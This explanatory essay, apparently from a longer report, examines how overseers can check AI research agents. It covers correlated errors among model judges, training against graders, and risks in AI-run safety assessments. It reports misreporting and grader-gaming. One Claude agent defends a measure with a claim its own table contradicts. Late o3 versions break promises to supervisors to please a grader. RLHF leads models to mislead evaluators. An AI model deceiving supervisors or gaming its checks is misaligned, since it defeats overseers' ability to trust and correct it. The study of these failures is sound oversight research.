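The three Claude agents in the first row wrongly concluded that electrons produce a sharper burst than muons, because they all measured the share of photons arriving in the first fifth or quarter of each event's own duration. At 10 metres from the detector, this share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, but the share arriving within a nanosecond was 17% for electrons and 37% for muons. Electrons produced about eight times as many photons, and a few late ones stretched the event so that most of the rest fell in its first quarter. At 25 metres, the agents' measure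 no longer separated the particles.

The partly false background information included the claim that electrons have the larger share of early photons. All five Claude agents tested this claim and rejected it. One of them then chose a different measure, the overall spread of arrival times, and defended it by claiming that a muon's light naturally spreads over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave 6.7 nanoseconds at 10 metres. An overseer who had seen this agent correct the false claim might well have trusted the rest of its report.

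The study shows that this failure happens, but not how often. It used one simulation, and Eulig alone classified the attempts. The models it tested are no longer the newest, but *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) found related weaknesses in newer ones. It tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, on 203 tasks in the life sciences. Agents sometimes noticed a problem with the evidence but left it out of their conclusions. GPT-6 Astra averaged 73 out of 100 on proposing and defending hypotheses. Across all the models, nearly half of the 94 submitted hypotheses earned no credit for novelty.

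An agent may not have used the evidence it cites. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave agents 18 questions about gene activity in cells. Agents built on Claude answered 95% correctly with the data and 83% without any. Zhang and Li then removed or reversed the relevant evidence. Agents gave the right answer originally and responded properly to both changes only 41% of the time. In one test, an agent noticed that a gene was missing from the data and named it as the answer anyway. Hiding the gene names made agents much more likely to follow reversed evidence, which suggests that they had been relying on memory.

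Eulig proposes a check for wrong explanations that takes little effort. The overseer takes the agent's explanation, works out what it predicts under conditions the agent didn't use to support it, and runs the simulation there. This caught four of the seven cases. Catching the other three required already knowing a good measure, which an overseer won't have for a new discovery. Eulig also designed the checks after classifying the attempts, so they may do less well on new ones.

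The check depends on a simulation that people trust under the new conditions. Physicists have one for light in ice, because they have tested the underlying physics many times. To simulate space at 10<sup>-35</sup> metres, they would have to assume a theory of quantum gravity, possibly the one they wanted to check.

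## Shared errors and systems trained to pass the check

If ten AI systems test a theory of quantum gravity with simulations that all assume the same physics, an overseer learns little more from their agreement than from one system's result. Panels of economists and peer scores have the same weakness, because the people or models making the judgments may share mistakes. Training may also make a check less reliable, because a system trained to pass it may learn to do so without being right.

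### What ten opinions are worth

Errors are correlated when several sources tend to make them together. Suppose $n$ economists estimate how much a subsidy will raise rents. Their errors all have variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two economists have correlation $r$. The variance of their average estimate, as *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives it, is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(n-1)r].$$

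The average of $m$ independent economists would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the same formula as for countries that share economic shocks. The $n$ economists are worth

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. Ten economists with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8. A hundred are worth 1.98, and no number of them is worth more than 2, because $m$ approaches $1/r$ as $n$ grows. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called such upper bounds "remarkably low". Even with a correlation of 0.3, it takes 21 economists to match three independent ones.

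Shared errors also make unanimity much less reassuring. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong on about one question in twenty million. With a correlation of 0.5 between the hidden scores that determine their answers, they are all wrong on about one question in 66.

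The formula for $m$ describes how precise an average is, not how often a majority vote is right. It also misses any error that everyone makes every time. If all ten economists overestimate every rent increase by four points, this adds nothing to $r$, because a correlation only measures whether errors rise and fall together. Nobody can calculate $r$ without knowing the right answers, so for a claim about 2060, an overseer has to use a value of $r$ estimated from easier questions that have already been settled.

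### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more on their mistakes. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more, even after allowing for shared companies.

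In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend among 130 models, with more capable models making more similar mistakes. They compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers and subtracted the agreement expected by chance. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and its cause is still unknown.

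Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges favour models like themselves. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Llama scored 51%.

Newer models show the pattern too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs from a general benchmark and 300 pairs from a safety benchmark. The correlations and effective sizes in the table come from the general benchmark.

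| Panel | Correlation of errors | Independent judges it is worth | Majority right, general | Majority right, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| All eleven | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from different companies, yet they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. They were still the best panel on the general benchmark, because each was right more than 90% of the time. On the safety pairs, where they were only slightly more accurate than the small models, the mixed panel did best. The questions an overseer can't check are probably more like the safety pairs, since nobody can assume strong models are usually right about them.

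Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the nine were as informative as 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges, as did asking all nine to reason step by step.

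Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, roughly twice as many as the nine models. The comparison may favor people, because the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 human annotators gave. On an ambiguous sentence, the nine models might be marked wrong for sharing a sensible reading that most annotators didn't choose. But even on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent judges.

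Legal questions have firmer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but no one could tell from the vote alone which answer was right.

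*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved questions, and cites figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The 0.77 probably overstates how much the models have in common, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models face the same outcomes. Three forecasters who independently gave every event a probability near 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors, although they shared no misconception.

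Another of Spiro's results matters more to an overseer who hopes people will catch the models' mistakes. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters on Metaculus overestimated and underestimated much the same topics as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87. The models may have learned these biases from human writing, but with only five topics, the correlation could be a coincidence.

### What variety can restore

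Averaging several forecasts helps to the extent that they differ. Suppose $n$ forecasters give an event probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ with average $\bar{p}$, and let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$(\bar{p}-y)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-y)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-\bar{p})^2.$$

The left side is the Brier score of the average forecast. The right side is the average of the forecasters' individual scores minus a term for how far apart their forecasts are. If two forecasters give 60% and 80% to an event that happens, their scores average 0.10, and the combined forecast of 70% scores 0.09. If both had said 70%, combining their forecasts would not have improved the score.

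In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues tried every way of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one model, on 113 questions. The best team took two forecasts from a small model fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 was only the third-best forecaster on its own, but its forecasts were less like the others'. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so another set of questions might favour a different model.

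Adding judges to a panel doesn't help much if they resemble the ones already on it. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were worth only about two independent votes. They then replaced at most two members in panels of the five or seven most accurate models. This raised a measure of diversity by 25 to 56% and made the panels' majority votes slightly more accurate, even though the replacements ranked 15th or lower.

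An overseer can also vary what the systems read. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), discussion made groups of different models more accurate but didn't help groups of copies of the same model. Giving each agent its own share of the evidence prevented herding. Varying the method should help for a similar reason. To check the housing memo, one system could study cities that introduced a subsidy, another could work from landlords' costs, and a third could track where tenants moved. Each method can fail, but their errors should have less in common than the errors in three readings of the same ten papers. If all three systems have learned the same mistaken theory of rents, they may still misread the results in the same way.

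### Training against a judge

None of the models in these measurements had been trained to win over the panels that judged them. Such training can make a passed check weaker evidence that the work is sound. Suppose half of a system's policy memos contain a serious flaw, and a reviewer approves every sound memo but catches 95% of the flawed ones. About 5% of the approved memos are then flawed. The developer then rewards the system for approval until the reviewer approves every memo. If 70% of the memos are sound after this training and the rest contain flaws that the reviewer can't see, 30% of the approved memos are flawed, even though a larger share of the system's memos is sound than before.

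*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported an early example. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve. Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers and programs after this training, but accuracy barely changed. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose by 24 points for questions about long texts and by 18 points for programs. Evaluators had only three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

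These figures are no longer strong evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. The Gemini model that learned to impersonate its judge is better evidence for this kind of failure.

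A subtler worry is that a model may learn to care about the grader in general. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that serves one behaves exactly like a model that serves the other. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each version on different invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

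| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version adapted its behaviour far more to what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues saw a similar trend in coding tasks where the disputed preference was trivial, such as which quotation marks to use. Beliefs about the grader gained influence during training, while the influence of beliefs about users and developers stayed roughly the same. However, the trend varied between tasks, and these versions lacked the safety training that OpenAI normally adds.

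A developer can train a system on forecasts whose outcomes are known, where the best way to please the graders is to be right. If the system has learned to please the graders, its excellent track record is weak evidence that its advice on a strategy for 2060 is sound, because the best way to please them on that question may be to agree with them.

### Safety research that looks sound

Bowkis and colleagues think that shared errors and training for approval could together produce a disaster without any AI system intending one. They examine a plan in which AI agents research how to make the next, more capable agent safe. This research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If the risk looks low, the developer puts that agent to work, and it helps assess its own successor.

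Researchers can't safely test whether a powerful agent would cause serious harm by giving it the chance. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, judge how much these reveal, and combine many uncertain results that share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues class both the judging and the combining as fuzzy tasks, which are hard to supervise. Agents trained on people's flawed judgement of such work will make systematic errors that human reviewers will tend to miss.

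Human research contains such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why they may be harder to find in AI research. Training for approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes unlike human ones. Copies of an agent share weights and training data, so their errors are more correlated than those of separate people. Agents can produce so much research that links between the results become hard to trace. And making a superhuman system safe may depend on arguments that no human can follow.

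One example of shared assumptions is ten papers that each give some evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. If they are treated as independent, the papers together make scheming look very unlikely. But all ten might rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave.

This can matter a lot, as in the following example with invented numbers. Suppose the chance of scheming was 50% before the research. If the theory is right, each paper has an 80% chance of a reassuring result when the agent is safe and a 40% chance when it is scheming. All ten papers are reassuring. If the theory is certainly right and the papers are otherwise independent, the odds of safety double ten times, and the chance of scheming falls to 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case each paper has an 80% chance of a reassuring result whether or not the agent is scheming. The chance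 of scheming is then about 9%. Another ten reassuring papers would leave it at about 9%, because they would not test the theory.

In practice, nobody would have a list of the shared assumptions. A group of papers can depend on each other even if no two of them seem related. An agent could pick a few key papers to leave people less to combine, but then the result would depend on the agent's choice.

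In most sciences, later work would eventually expose a faulty theory. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't count on this, because the developer acts on the safety assessment. If it is too optimistic, a dangerous agent may be in use before anyone finds the mistake. A cautious release would provide some feedback, but mostly about situations where the agent can't do much damage.

### Why better training may not be enough

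The agents would therefore have to do this work well the first time. One approach is to train them on related tasks that people can score and hope that the skill generalises. For example, an agent trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent learns to predict misleading results. People also can't check whether the skill carried over, because they can't score the new experiments.

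How well models already write is weak evidence of how they will do on tasks where human judgement is flawed. Some people find it reassuring because good writing also has no precise standard. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people are fairly good at recognising good writing, so developers could train for it directly.

The other approach is scalable oversight, such as a debate that breaks the safety assessment into smaller questions. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because some of the smaller questions will still need difficult judgements, such as how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a strong one. The answers will also be probabilities with shared errors, which existing methods have no good way to combine. Bowkis and colleagues still think splitting up a question is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

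### Comparing AI research with human research

One reply is that people have the same problems. Human researchers read the same papers, share fashionable theories and write to please reviewers. The two teams of forecasters who agreed about COVID-19 policies had used the same epidemiological models. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has these faults, so their argument depends on AI research being worse. Measurements of correlated errors give some support for this, but most come from short questions with known answers, and no comparable measurements exist for whole research projects.

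The comparison also depends on what the developer would do without the AI research. If it would release the next agent anyway, with a smaller human-written assessment, the research could make the decision safer despite its shared errors. But the research would make the decision more dangerous if a thousand reassuring papers led the developer to release an agent it would otherwise have held back.

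### Keeping some checks out of training

Another reply is to train a system on some checks and hold others back for testing. For example, a developer could reward the system for giving consistent probabilities to an event and its negation, then test whether its conditional probabilities are also consistent. In a similar test, correcting GPT-4o mini's contradictions on some rules didn't reliably make it more consistent on others.

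Højmark and colleagues' experiment is itself a check of this kind. It measures whether a model serves the grader or the developer, which ordinary training scores can't reveal because both kinds of model earn the same rewards. The researchers put the conflicting preferences into training documents instead of the prompt because models can recognise a test. In one case, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between the grader and the user as a test, and sided with the user.

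A held-back check loses its value if the developer keeps using it to choose between systems. Suppose it catches 90% of dangerous systems, so each one has a 10% chance of passing. If the developer trains ten dangerous versions, and the check's mistakes on them are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 65%. Repeated selection can therefore have an effect similar to training on the check, even if nobody trains on it. The developer should record how many versions failed before one passed, and keep at least one check for the final decision. If a system fails that final check, the developer needs to find the cause instead of changing things until the system passes.

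### Replaying research that people have finished

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing agents on research that people completed after the agents' training data ended. An agent could receive a project's early notes, code and meeting records and continue the work. Researchers already know how the project turned out, so they can check whether the agent's judgements were sound. They could use the same projects to test whether skill on easily scored tasks generalises, or whether a method such as debate helps non-experts.

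Other tests in the paper address shared errors directly. Agents could forecast sets of related events, which would show whether they combine dependent evidence correctly. In another exercise, one team has an agent hide mistakes in a collection of papers, and a second team tries to find them with an agent's help. This would show which kinds of error get past reviewers, though mistakes hidden on purpose may differ from those training produces by accident.

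Suitable projects are scarcest for the newest models, because the least research has been published since their training data ended. Bowkis and colleagues propose using older, weaker models to get more cases, but a method that works on those may fail on a system that is better than people at research. Finished projects also tend to be ones whose questions somebody managed to answer. An agent that judges them well has shown that it can predict experimental results, but an overseer would still have to guess how well it judges questions that no experiment can settle.
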